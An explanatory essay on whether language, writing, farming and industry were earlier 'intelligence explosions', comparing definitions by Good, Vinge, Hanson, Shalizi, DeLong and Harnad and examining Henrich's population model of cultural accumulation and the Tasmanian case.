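# Past intelligence explosions: whether language, writing, farming and industry are precedents for an AI singularity

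## What does it mean to say that humanity has already had intelligence explosions?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence in which each gain makes the next one easier or faster. The phrase usually refers to a future in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one. But several economists, computer scientists and scholars of culture think humanity has already had intelligence explosions. In their view, spoken language, and much later writing, set off a rapid rise in intelligence, as many people now expect AI to do.

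In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) use writing as an example. They describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without knowing what they did for the economy as a whole. They argue that the accounting system was in effect more intelligent than the scribe, although nobody's brain had changed. They treat language similarly. It made possible what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet, in which knowledge builds up across generations without each person having to rediscover it.

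If language, writing, farming and industry were intelligence explosions, AI may be the latest in a series, and the earlier ones may help us predict what will happen. Whether they were depends on how "intelligence explosion" is defined, and people use the phrase to mean quite different things.

### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1959 report, quoted in Stafforini's collection of passages on the subject, Good wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur once a machine could design a better machine. He gave the standard definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), where he imagined a machine that could far outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, which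 could design better ones still, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reasons that a machine more intelligent than people will also be better than people at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. Since people designed the machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. This is recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly uses its own abilities to improve those same abilities. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, doubts that the chain has to start. He observes that a chimpanzee is far cleverer than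 an ant but still cannot make a mind cleverer than its own, and it is an assumption that humans can.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" into general use. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, applied it to the moment when technology creates intelligence greater than ours and our old models of the world stop working. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Some people in the AI industry now describe the singularity as already happening. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wonders in his newsletter *Import AI 458* how to come to terms with "living through the singularity".

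Vinge was already looking for precedents in the 1993 essay. Vinge argued that animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines that ran such experiments faster still would, in Vinge's view, leave us as far behind as we left the other animals. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) compared the singularity to the printing press, agriculture and fire, and thought the closest match was perhaps the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom.

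Even if these events are analogous to a singularity, most of them don't qualify as one by Vinge's own definition. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge comments that von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considers superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Writing produced no superhuman intellect, unless a literate society counts as one. Vinge gives some support for counting it, since he holds in the same essay that whenever people get better at finding information and passing it on, they have in some sense increased their natural intelligence.

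### Four things a past singularity might be

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, some of which conflict. A few writers use the term for the moment when progress becomes infinite, while others use it for the moment when progress begins to slow down. Claims about the past require only four meanings, but these need to be kept separate.

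Someone who calls a past event a singularity may mean that output, population or knowledge began to grow much faster than before. Industry is the usual example. According to the economic historian Brad DeLong, an economy before 1800 looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, and its changes became visible only over perhaps 500 years. DeLong argues in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013) that after about 1750, changes in production became the driving force of a single century's history. One can check a claim of faster growth against numbers, where they exist, but it is not yet a claim about intelligence, since an economy might speed up because people found a better fuel.

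Or the writer may mean a horizon, a change that people living before it could not see past. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, compares the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, where nothing is infinite but an outside observer has difficulty seeing further in. Vinge's 2005 talk likewise allows that nothing need become infinite. A horizon in this sense depends on when the observer lives, since the factory town that nobody foresaw in 1600 was ordinary to the children born there. It is also a rather easy test to pass, because most large changes in history surprised the people who lived through them.

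The meaning closest to Good's is a feedback loop, in which gains speed up further gains. An essay from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contrasts people, who can pass on useful ideas in words, with virus particles, which cannot pass useful mutations to other particles around the world. Some ideas, such as the printing press and the World Wide Web, then help other ideas travel faster. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates three more specific loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it requires only training a new model, while the production loop requires building a factory.

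Feedback produces an explosion only if each improvement leads, on average, to at least one more of the same size, so that the total grows without limit. If each improvement leads to only half of another, one initial improvement yields 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to 2, and the process dies out. At nine-tenths the total is 10, and the process still dies out. A historian who shows that writing helped people improve their ways of writing, or that printing helped them improve their ways of printing, has therefore shown that feedback existed, but not that it was strong enough to cause an explosion. Its strength is harder to establish from the surviving evidence.

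Finally, the writer may mean that a new collective unit came into being and that this unit, not its members, does the thinking. Evans and colleagues use this meaning, borrowing biology's idea of a major evolutionary transition, in which formerly separate units come to act or reproduce as one, or information is passed on in a new way. For example, cells that once lived alone became parts of a body. The nearest entry in Sandberg's list is the "metasystem transition", in which several systems join under a higher level of control that is rudimentary at first, then specialise as the control improves. This kind of change need not be fast, so a bureaucracy could be a new unit of thought even in a kingdom whose economy did not grow for a thousand years.

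The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) divides thinking about the singularity into three schools. Accelerating Change, the school of Kurzweil, holds that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Event Horizon, Vinge's school, holds that minds better than ours will make the future fundamentally stranger. Intelligence Explosion, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky, holds that once technology improves intelligence, the improved intelligence can build better technology, which improves intelligence again. Yudkowsky thinks the three support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, anyone who extends today's trend in computing power to the year 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will not change the pace, contrary to Intelligence Explosion, and that we can predict what follows them, contrary to Event Horizon.

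Yudkowsky's schools correspond fairly well to the growth, horizon and feedback meanings, but none of them is about collective units. Language and writing look most like explosions under the collective meaning, which is also the furthest from what Good described.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

People who say that growth "exploded" may be describing curves with very different shapes. Suppose a quantity such as a society's stock of useful knowledge is 1 today and will be 2 in a hundred years. At least three differently shaped curves fit those two values.

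In linear growth, a quantity gains the same amount every century. If it starts at 1 and gains 1 each century, it reaches 3 after two centuries and 11 after ten. If it instead grows exponentially, doubling every century, it reaches 4 after two centuries and 1,024 after ten. Its doubling time stays at 100 years. The quantity becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity grows. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the second 50, the third 25 and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 200 years.

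| Years from the start | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 150 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 175 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 187.5 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 200 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

An observer with rough data could hardly tell the three apart for the first hundred years. The hyperbolic column follows the formula 200/(200 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years elapsed. Its growth rate is proportional to its size, so it grows 0.5% a year at size 1, 1% at size 2 and 2% at size 4.

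Sandberg discusses a single equation that covers all these cases. If *X* is knowledge, its increase per year is *gX*^φ, where *g* is a constant and the exponent φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps people to produce more. When φ is 0, existing knowledge makes no difference and growth is linear. When φ is 1, growth is exponential. Between 0 and 1, existing knowledge helps, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Above 1, knowledge reaches infinity in a finite time, even if φ is only slightly above 1. With φ at 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, so if the first takes a century, knowledge reaches infinity in roughly 1,500 years.

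Some growth theorists rule out any φ above 1 because it implies infinite knowledge by a particular date, which nobody expects. Sandberg finds this too hasty, since a formula may describe several centuries well and then fail when something outside the model interferes. The infinity is better read as a sign that the formula will break down around that date and some other pattern will replace it.

The same arithmetic appears in arguments about AI. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, which Yudkowsky has since marked as obsolete. Yudkowsky supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that AI systems as capable as people take over the designing. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, and the next takes six months. The intervals keep halving and add up to four years, at which point speed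 would become infinite. Chalmers grants that infinite speed is physically impossible but sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits. Chalmers therefore uses "singularity" only for Good's recursive mechanism, regardless of its speed or where it stops.

A jump in growth, the first meaning above, need not be hyperbolic. An economy might double at a steady pace for a long time and then switch to a shorter, equally steady doubling time. The economist Robin Hanson reads the historical record this way, while others see one continuous acceleration.

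### The argument from past explosions

Most of the writers who appeal to history rely on something like the following argument, though few of them write it out:

1. Certain past changes, such as language, writing, farming or industry, were intelligence explosions or singularities.
2. Those changes had a common cause or followed a common pattern.
3. AI belongs with them.
4. So the cause or pattern tells us something about AI.

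This argument relies on a reference class, a set of past cases assumed to be similar enough to a new case to predict it. It works only if "explosion" means the same thing throughout. Showing that industry raised the growth rate doesn't support the conclusion that AI will produce a new kind of collective mind, because that is a different sense of "explosion". The second premise also requires a connection between the past cases. If language spread ideas, farming fed more people and steam engines replaced muscle, these may be three unrelated ways of speeding up history, and they would then give no basis for predicting what AI will do.

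The third premise attracts the most criticism. The basis for the objection is already present in Yudkowsky's description of the Event Horizon school, which holds that human brains produced all the progress so far and that technology will soon improve on human intelligence itself.

Good's case for an explosion does not depend on any of this history. Chalmers puts it in three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds unless something intervenes, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort to stop it. Someone could accept all three premises and reject the claim that writing transformed human thought, or the reverse.

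Those who do argue from history arrive at three different conclusions.

One conclusion people draw from past intelligence explosions is that another jump is due. Hanson is the best-known source of this reasoning, which depends on taking "intelligence explosion" to mean a jump in economic growth. If the economy has moved to a much faster pace more than once, another such move should not astonish anyone. A handful of cases makes another jump less surprising, but it is too few to show that one is due, when it would happen or what would cause it.

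Evans and colleagues predict the form of the next explosion rather than its timing. They think the idea of a single giant mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. They expect the explosion to be social, with billions of people working among hundreds of billions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. They would therefore put as much effort into institutions for these agents as into the agents themselves. The whole forecast depends on the third premise, that AI follows the path of the earlier transitions, which they introduce with an "if" in their opening paragraph.

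The remaining conclusion, that the singularity is nothing new, comes in two conflicting versions. One is that it has already happened. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), identifies it with the industrial revolution and says it was over by the end of 1918. DeLong agrees, and in a later introduction to the 2013 post he doubts that we will ever again see so deep a change happen so quickly, which is close to the opposite of saying that another jump is due. The other version, held by Kelly and the cultural theorist William Benzon, is that such changes recur. Benzon, on the blog New Savanna (2017), says that new regimes of this sort have appeared before in human history and have no sharp boundaries. Kelly calls language "a singularity of sorts" that its first speakers never noticed, and expects the next one to feel just as ordinary to the people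 living through it.

Like Shalizi, Evans and colleagues treat bureaucracy as part of what made the past explosive. They describe it as social intelligence built into an institution. Shalizi describes bureaucracies and markets as vast systems that calculate without pause and are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence".

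## Which past changes are counted, and by what test?

Writers rarely agree on which past changes count as singularities. DeLong names three in *Writing is (and other things are) not “naturally” human* (2015) and thinks there may now be a fourth. Shalizi counts only one in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*. Robin Hanson, in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), is fairly confident of two and thinks there may have been four. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *Post-Gutenberg Galaxy* (1991), counts only changes in how people communicate. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* accepts Hanson's economic jumps and puts an advance in information before each one.

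| Author | Date | Events counted | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harnad | 1991 | Language, writing, print, with electronic networks about to follow | A qualitative effect on how people think |
| Hanson, IEEE Spectrum | 2008 | Farming and industry; more speculatively, animal brains and the first humans | Growth becomes 60 to 250 times as fast |
| Shalizi, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* | 2010 | The industrial revolution, over by the end of 1918 | A checklist of six features |
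| DeLong | 2013 | The industrial revolution | Economic change drives a single century's history |
| DeLong | 2015 | Language, agriculture, writing, "perhaps now a fourth" | Human life changes beyond recognition |
| Foresight Institute | Undated | Farming and industry, each after an advance in information | Hanson's jump in growth |

No event appears on every list. Harnad's and Hanson's lists share no events, unless Hanson's "first humans" stands for the arrival of language.

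### Industry as the only singularity

Shalizi introduces his idea as a "semi-crank pet notion", but the argument is orderly. He takes the features that science fiction gives to the coming Singularity and finds all of them in the long nineteenth century:

1. Technology grew exponentially but unpredictably, and even geniuses could not extrapolate it far ahead.
2. Human life changed massively and bewilderingly, including its ecology, its mentality and its social organisation.
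3. The age-old constraints of space and time disappeared.
4. People embraced the fusion of humanity and machines.
5. Vast, inhuman systems arose for processing information, communicating and controlling. Shalizi means the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracies, both public and private.
6. Those systems had an implacable drive to expand and to draw in more and more of the world.

The checklist clearly meets two of the four senses of "singularity", the horizon and the new collective unit. If even geniuses could not extrapolate technology, people in 1750 could not see past what was coming, and markets and bureaucracies process information on a scale that no member could manage. The checklist meets the growth sense only in part, because exponential growth can be slow and steady, so one also has to know that growth before industry was much slower. It does not meet Good's sense, the feedback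 loop, because Shalizi doesn't argue that a bureaucracy gets better at improving bureaucracies as it takes in more of the world, only that it gets bigger.

All six items in the list describe the present at least as well as they describe 1900, so the list also gives no reason for the Singularity to have ended in 1918. Shalizi has since dropped the end date. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and the political scientist Henry Farrell say that the Singularity began two centuries ago and that AI is another stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution". They write that many scholars have asked whether AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across the whole economy as steam power and electricity were, but have paid less attention to the new ways of organising people that made industrial production possible.

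DeLong added the economic content that Shalizi's idea lacked, using people's daily work as evidence. For nearly all of history, typical people hunted, farmed, herded, spun, wove, dug and built. In the richest cities, only a small and shrinking share of people now do such work, and most of them control machines. Everyone else teaches, nurses, entertains, does research or keeps the division of labour running. These societies have enough food, clothing and shelter for everyone, so they have left what DeLong calls the realm of necessity.

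DeLong divides the change into two stages. The years 1750 to 1870 opened up the possibilities, and the years 1870 to 2010 set the patterns into which the rest of the world is likely to grow. He thought the change was unfinished, since by his figures only a tenth of the world's people lived in countries where income per head exceeded $20,000 a year. But he thought its direction was now visible, so on his account we have already passed the horizon, even though most of the change is still to come.

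Two years later DeLong published the list in the table. It leaves out industry, unless industry is the unnamed fourth item. He starts from bands of about fifty people with stone tools in the Horn of Africa and asks what has taken us so far from that life. Writing is on the list because it was once deeply strange. In the *Iliad*, King Proetus sends Bellerophon to a king abroad with a folded tablet scratched with "many deadly signs", a request to have Bellerophon killed. DeLong takes the passage to show that Homer's audience found writing unnatural.

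More recently he has treated writing as the central change. DeLong (2025), in *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?*, argues that humanity has no need to build a superintelligence because its collective brain already is one. A collective brain is a population whose linked members together hold and produce more knowledge than any one of them could. In his 2026 introduction to Shalizi's slides, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, he dated this superintelligence to about 3000 BC, when people began to write and calculate. All these views are consistent only because DeLong uses "singularity" in different senses, writing about production in 2013 and about a new collective unit in 2026.

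The slides also use the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence and intellect, which helps clarify the phrase "intelligence explosion". For Barzun, intelligence belongs to one person and dies with that person. Intellect is intelligence that a community has stored in signs, habits and chains of reasoning. Making the alphabet took many acts of intelligence, but a child can now learn it without repeating any of them. In Barzun's terms, writing enlarged intellect rather than intelligence.

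### The quarrel over writing

The most important disagreement is over writing. Hanson holds that whatever lay behind farming and industry was far more powerful than fire, writing, computers or plastics. He thinks most innovations happen within an era of growth without changing its pace. Harnad and, in his later work, DeLong treat writing as one of the few events that belong on any list of such changes.

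Hanson uses DeLong's estimates of world output over the past 7,000 years and sees in them a fairly steady doubling about every 900 years until the last few centuries. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) dates the appearance of writing to around 3400 BC, about 1,600 years into the series. If writing had set off an explosion in the growth sense, the doubling time should have fallen sharply afterwards, but Hanson finds no such fall.

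At Hanson's pace, output grew about 3.4 times in the 1,600 years before writing, which is fewer than two doublings. If the earliest estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the true doubling time before writing could have been anything from roughly 600 to 2,000 years. The estimates are rough enough for such an error, since DeLong made the series by joining modern output figures to older population figures, as Hanson explains in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). Writing may therefore have doubled the pace of growth without leaving a clear trace. But a sixtyfold increase would be obvious even in these estimates, so Hanson is right that writing was no singularity by his own test.

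Harnad applies a different test, which is whether a change altered how people thought, and he thinks speech, writing and print each did. Speech let people state propositions, which can be true or false. Writing preserved those propositions independently of any speaker, and print preserved them independently of any copyist. Writing was slower than speech and allowed less back-and-forth, but it made writers more exact and let them redraft. Science gained more from it than literature did, since scientific claims suffer more from the limits of memory and word of mouth. William Benzon (2023), in *The Evolution of Cognition*, offers a narrower test of the same kind. He and David Hays argue that culture has so far evolved four mechanisms for forming abstract concepts, the earliest tied to speech and the next to writing.

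For much of its history, writing was limited to a small class of scribes, so even a large effect on their thinking might have done little to raise a farming kingdom's output.

The list at issue in Hanson's debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky was animal brains, human brains, farming and industry. Yudkowsky rejects Hanson's measure. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he grants that farming was a watershed, but he doubts that a hundred times as many people produced a hundred times as much accumulated thought. Farming interests him because it led to writing.

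Much of this disagreement is about definitions, but part of it is factual. If writing made useful knowledge accumulate much faster, and useful knowledge raises output, then output should have taken off at some point. Anyone who treats writing as the central change has to say that output took off only about five thousand years later, after print and science. That may be true, but it would make writing one of several conditions for an explosion rather than its trigger.

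### Does an advance in information come first?

The Foresight Institute essay tries to give writing a place in Hanson's history. It argues that handing someone a pencil and paper is an easy way to produce greater-than-human intelligence, since the person can then multiply ten-digit numbers, which is very hard to do unaided. But it adds that intelligence matters for what it gets done, so we may as well measure singularities by the growth of the world economy. That measure leads to Hanson's list, which doesn't include writing.

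The essay describes each jump as a "ka-boom", where the "ka" is an advance in information and the "boom" is the physical change that follows. It counts writing as a forerunner, since writing and "proto-writing" (cave pictures and tally marks) came before farming. Likewise, printing and science came before industry, and computers and the internet come before whatever is next.

The order is right for industry, since Gutenberg's press dates from about 1440, some three centuries before the industrial revolution. According to the essay, the number of scientific papers doubled every 15 years from the 1700s, and the industrial economy later doubled at the same rate.

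Writing came more than four thousand years too late to be farming's "ka". Hanson dates the first farmers to about 10,000 years ago, and writing is roughly 5,400 years old. The remaining candidates are the cave pictures and tally marks, some of which are tens of thousands of years older than farming. If a gap that long is allowed, almost any earlier advance could count as the forerunner of almost any later jump. The essay also concedes that nobody can measure how fast proto-writing grew.

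There is also a good case for the reverse order. In Yudkowsky's account, farmers stayed in one place and traded repeatedly with the same people, so they ran up debts and needed to record them. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity*, a review of research on early societies, similarly reports that larger populations needed more organisation to stay stable, though it warns that no single cause explains how societies became more complex. So the information-first pattern fits one of the two past cases.

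The essay nonetheless bases a forecast on it. Growth sped up by a factor of about 250 with farming and about 60 with industry, so the second factor was roughly a quarter of the first. If the next factor is a quarter of 60, or 15, the economy's doubling time will fall from 15 years to one, which is about the pace at which computing has improved. The essay expects this between the 2020s and the 2040s, though it calls the reasoning "a shot in the dark". Two jumps give only one ratio between jumps, which is not enough to establish a trend.

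### AI beside writing and print

Several papers from 2025 use the communication lists to classify AI. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large AI models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, and contrasts them with steam and electricity. Steam affected culture, but a steam engine does not carry or organise what people know. Writing and print let people use information that others produced. A market price summarises in one number how a product came to be made. A large model both summarises information and lets people use what others produced, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

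Farrell and colleagues separate the kind of technology from the size of its effects. Their example is Wikipedia, a new cultural technology whose effects may have been limited. AI could therefore be the same kind of technology as writing but much less important.

Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, go further. They call writing arguably the first great cognitive revolution and print the second, and say that AI surpasses both because it can produce knowledge as well as store and spread it. They put this into a formula, in which a person's cognitive output is

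*P* = *A* · *C*^α · *K*^β · *E*^γ

Here *C* is the person's mental capacity, *K* the knowledge available, *E* the effort spent and *A* a constant, and the exponents add up to 1. Writing and print multiply *K*, while AI multiplies *C* and *E*. AI counts as a revolution if it raises the return on extra capacity or effort by at least some factor τ (tau).

If each exponent is one third and AI doubles both capacity and effort, the return rises by a factor of 2^⅓ × 2^⅓, or about 1.6. Writing would achieve the same increase if it made four times as much knowledge available, since 4^⅓ is also about 1.6. The formula shows no difference in kind between AI and writing. It also doesn't show that either was a revolution, because Fang and colleagues give no value for the threshold τ. Both would pass if τ were 1.5 and fail if it were 2. The same paper places AI in a second series, after farming and industry,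 that omits writing and print.

Others use the information test but still leave writing out. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) counts three great changes in how information spreads on Earth: life, human language and AI. It argues that earlier information technologies improved storage, transmission and retrieval, but people still had to interpret and judge the information. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* holds that writing transformed how people think, but does not use it to predict how fast AI will spread, because the move from speech to writing took millennia.

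### Could anyone draw up the list without hindsight?

These lists could easily be longer. *AI's Euclid's Elements Moment* (2025) counts the alphabet as a cognitive revolution separate from earlier writing, and compares it to the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. *Smart Learning in the 21st Century* (2025) puts consciousness before speech and writing. *A Second Human Singularity?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, suggests a single human singularity, which began when our ancestors realised that other creatures have minds and so became far better at teaching and learning. Its test is whether there was a series of improvements that each enabled further ones. This is unusually close to Good's test, although the post does not address whether the feedback was strong enough to cause an explosion.

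A stricter test can exclude every past change. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that no past transition was a strict singularity, because people eventually brought each one under control with new norms and institutions.

Harnad's test depends heavily on judgement. He excludes the typewriter, the photocopier and the telephone as merely quantitative improvements, but admits that a purist could say the same of print. Shalizi's checklist is less open to hindsight in one respect, because he took its items from stories about the future rather than choosing them to suit the nineteenth century. But most of the items are matters of degree, and he doesn't say how many an event must meet, or how fully. Sumerian writing, for example, arguably met some of them by helping to create a bureaucracy and weakening the limits of space and time.

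Only Hanson's test could be applied by someone who knew no history. With a long enough table of output, that person could find the points where the doubling time fell sharply, and would identify farming and industry without having heard of either. But the test still relies partly on hindsight. Hanson takes the range of 60 to 250 from the two jumps it describes. To reach his longer list, he also has to change what he measures, from the size of the universe to the size of brains and then to population and output, and these look like one series only because we know what happened.

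Harnad's fourth revolution, which he called "skywriting", is the only entry in the table that someone counted before it happened. He had been arguing with strangers, mostly students and programmers, in an online discussion group about AI, and the exchange led him to a new problem that he worked on for years. A printed journal might take a year to publish a paper, and replies took several more years. He predicted that networks would let scholars argue at nearly the speed of talk while keeping the permanence of print.

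Farrell and colleagues do see a landmark around 2000, but for a different reason. By then nearly all text, pictures and film had become digital, so anyone could copy them endlessly and send them instantly. Harnad picked the right medium, but his test gives us no agreed way to settle whether that medium has changed how people think, as he believes writing did.

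## How does better communication make knowledge grow faster?

It is hard to settle whether a medium changes how people think, but easier to study whether it makes useful knowledge build up faster. Psychologists, anthropologists and archaeologists now have a fairly exact account of how a medium could do this. Anyone who calls language, writing or print an intelligence explosion needs such an account to explain why each gain led to more gains.

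### The cultural ratchet

Michael Tomasello compared the growth of knowledge to a ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn forwards but not back. For knowledge to build up, somebody has to improve a tool, and other people have to copy the improvement well enough that it lasts until someone improves it again. Tomasello thought the copying was harder. Chimpanzees invent new behaviour fairly often, but other chimpanzees copy it so loosely that it tends to die out.

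When people reliably preserve and pass on what they learn, they can build things that nobody could have invented alone. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes how they chain known techniques together, recombine them or put them to new uses. In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) reduce the basic process to four steps: someone changes a behaviour, others learn the change, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats. They think some other species may manage all four steps, but only humans are known to go further, for instance by combining techniques from separate traditions.

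The image of a ratchet is misleading in one way, because people do forget things. Vaesen and Houkes (2017), in *Complexity and technological evolution*, even argue that there is too little good evidence to say whether technology generally grows more complex over the generations. So it matters when people retain knowledge and when they lose it.

### How many people it takes to keep a skill

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) builds a mathematical model of *N* people who practise a skill such as making fishing nets. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best netmaker. Most do worse because they misremember or misunderstand, but a few do better through luck or experiment. In the model, α (alpha) is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β (beta) is how much the copies vary.

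Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The best of *N* people then stands, on average, β ln *N* above the group's mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. A typical copy falls α below the best person, but the long tail of unusually good copies raises the average copy by 0.577β. Adding these together gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

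change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill improves when the second term is larger than the first. The two are equal at a critical number of learners,

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on. The critical number is about 620 people when the ratio is 7, about 1,670 when it is 8, and about 4,550 when it is 9. Each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the required population by about 2.7.

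At a ratio of 7, only about one copy in 1,100 is better than the original. A village of 100 learners would produce such a copy about once every eleven generations, and in the meantime each generation would learn from a worse netmaker than the last. So when there are fewer learners than the critical number, a skill decays even though nobody has become less intelligent.

*N* counts the people who can learn from one another, which may be far more or far fewer than the people in one settlement. Suppose forty villages have 100 learners each, and the ratio is 7. If the villages never meet, average skill falls by 1.8β per generation. If they all learn from one another, it rises by 1.9β. The people and their brains are the same in both cases, and only the links between them differ. This is the most exact form of the collective brain idea, which differs from the social brain hypothesis that ties the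 size of groups to the size of individual brains.

Better communication can raise *N* by letting people learn from more distant experts, or lower α by making instructions clearer. But it may also lower β, which slows improvement. The table shows the effect of several changes on a skill with α at 7 and β at 1.

| Change | α | β | *N* | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
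| Starting point | 7 | 1 | 1,000 | +0.5 |
| Twice as many linked learners | 7 | 1 | 2,000 | +1.2 |
| Ten times as many linked learners | 7 | 1 | 10,000 | +2.8 |
| Typical loss in copying halves | 3.5 | 1 | 1,000 | +4.0 |
| Loss and scatter both halve | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | +0.2 |
| Perfect copying | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

Perfect copying prevents improvement as well as loss, because every learner ends up exactly as good as the best person of the last generation. A medium such as print gives every reader the same text, so in this model it speeds up learning only if readers then do different things with what they have read.

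### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain a puzzle in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and left their descendants 200 kilometres from the mainland. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

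Some of the missing skills seem to have existed in Tasmania earlier. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites at around the same time, though some archaeologists suspect that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals. Stone tools, however, slowly improved.

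About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Henrich leaves out children, assumes that men and women learned different skills, and estimates that there were roughly 1,000 linked learners, or 800 without the elderly. A population of 1,000 learners can keep any skill whose ratio α/β is below about 7.5. A skill with a ratio of 8 loses 0.5β per generation in a population that size, but gains 0.9β among 4,000 learners. Skills above the threshold therefore decay while easier ones continue to improve, which matches the record, where bone tools declined and stone tools improved.

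Henrich argues that the Tasmanians did not simply give up tools they no longer needed. He compares them with the Ona and Yahgan peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who also lived by hunting and gathering on a cold, windy coast. The Ona and Yahgan had bows, seal nets and barbed fishing spears, and they made bone-tipped arrows in fourteen steps with seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes climate a poor explanation for the Tasmanian losses, but it does not show that population explains them. The model shows that isolation could have caused the losses, but it cannot establish that it did, because nobody has measured α or β for a Tasmanian bone tool.

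The archaeological evidence is also less favourable than it first appears. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) point out in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that bone points are the only artefact type Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. If isolation destroys the most difficult skills first, bone points should have outlasted the baskets.

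Henrich and eight co-authors, including Boyd, replied later that year. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* argues that one has to look at whole packages of skills, because a simple part can disappear along with the complicated thing it belonged to. A bow, for instance, is useless to people who have forgotten how to make bowstrings. Bone tools may similarly have gone out of use when people stopped sewing warm clothes, as Henrich had suggested in 2004, but the evidence for sewn clothing in Tasmania is indirect. The reply leaves a full defence of the Tasmanian case to a separate paper and says that little in the theory depends on it. That seems right, so the theory needs better evidence from elsewhere.

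### Do larger populations have better tools?

Islands are a good place to study this because the sea limits how much people can learn from their neighbours. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact, counting the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. For example, according to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as sixteen.

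Among ten Pacific societies, those with more people had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. The effect is weak, since Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only five to six times as many kinds of tool. The sample is also small, and the anthropologist Dwight Read, in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, disputes that the data support Henrich's model.

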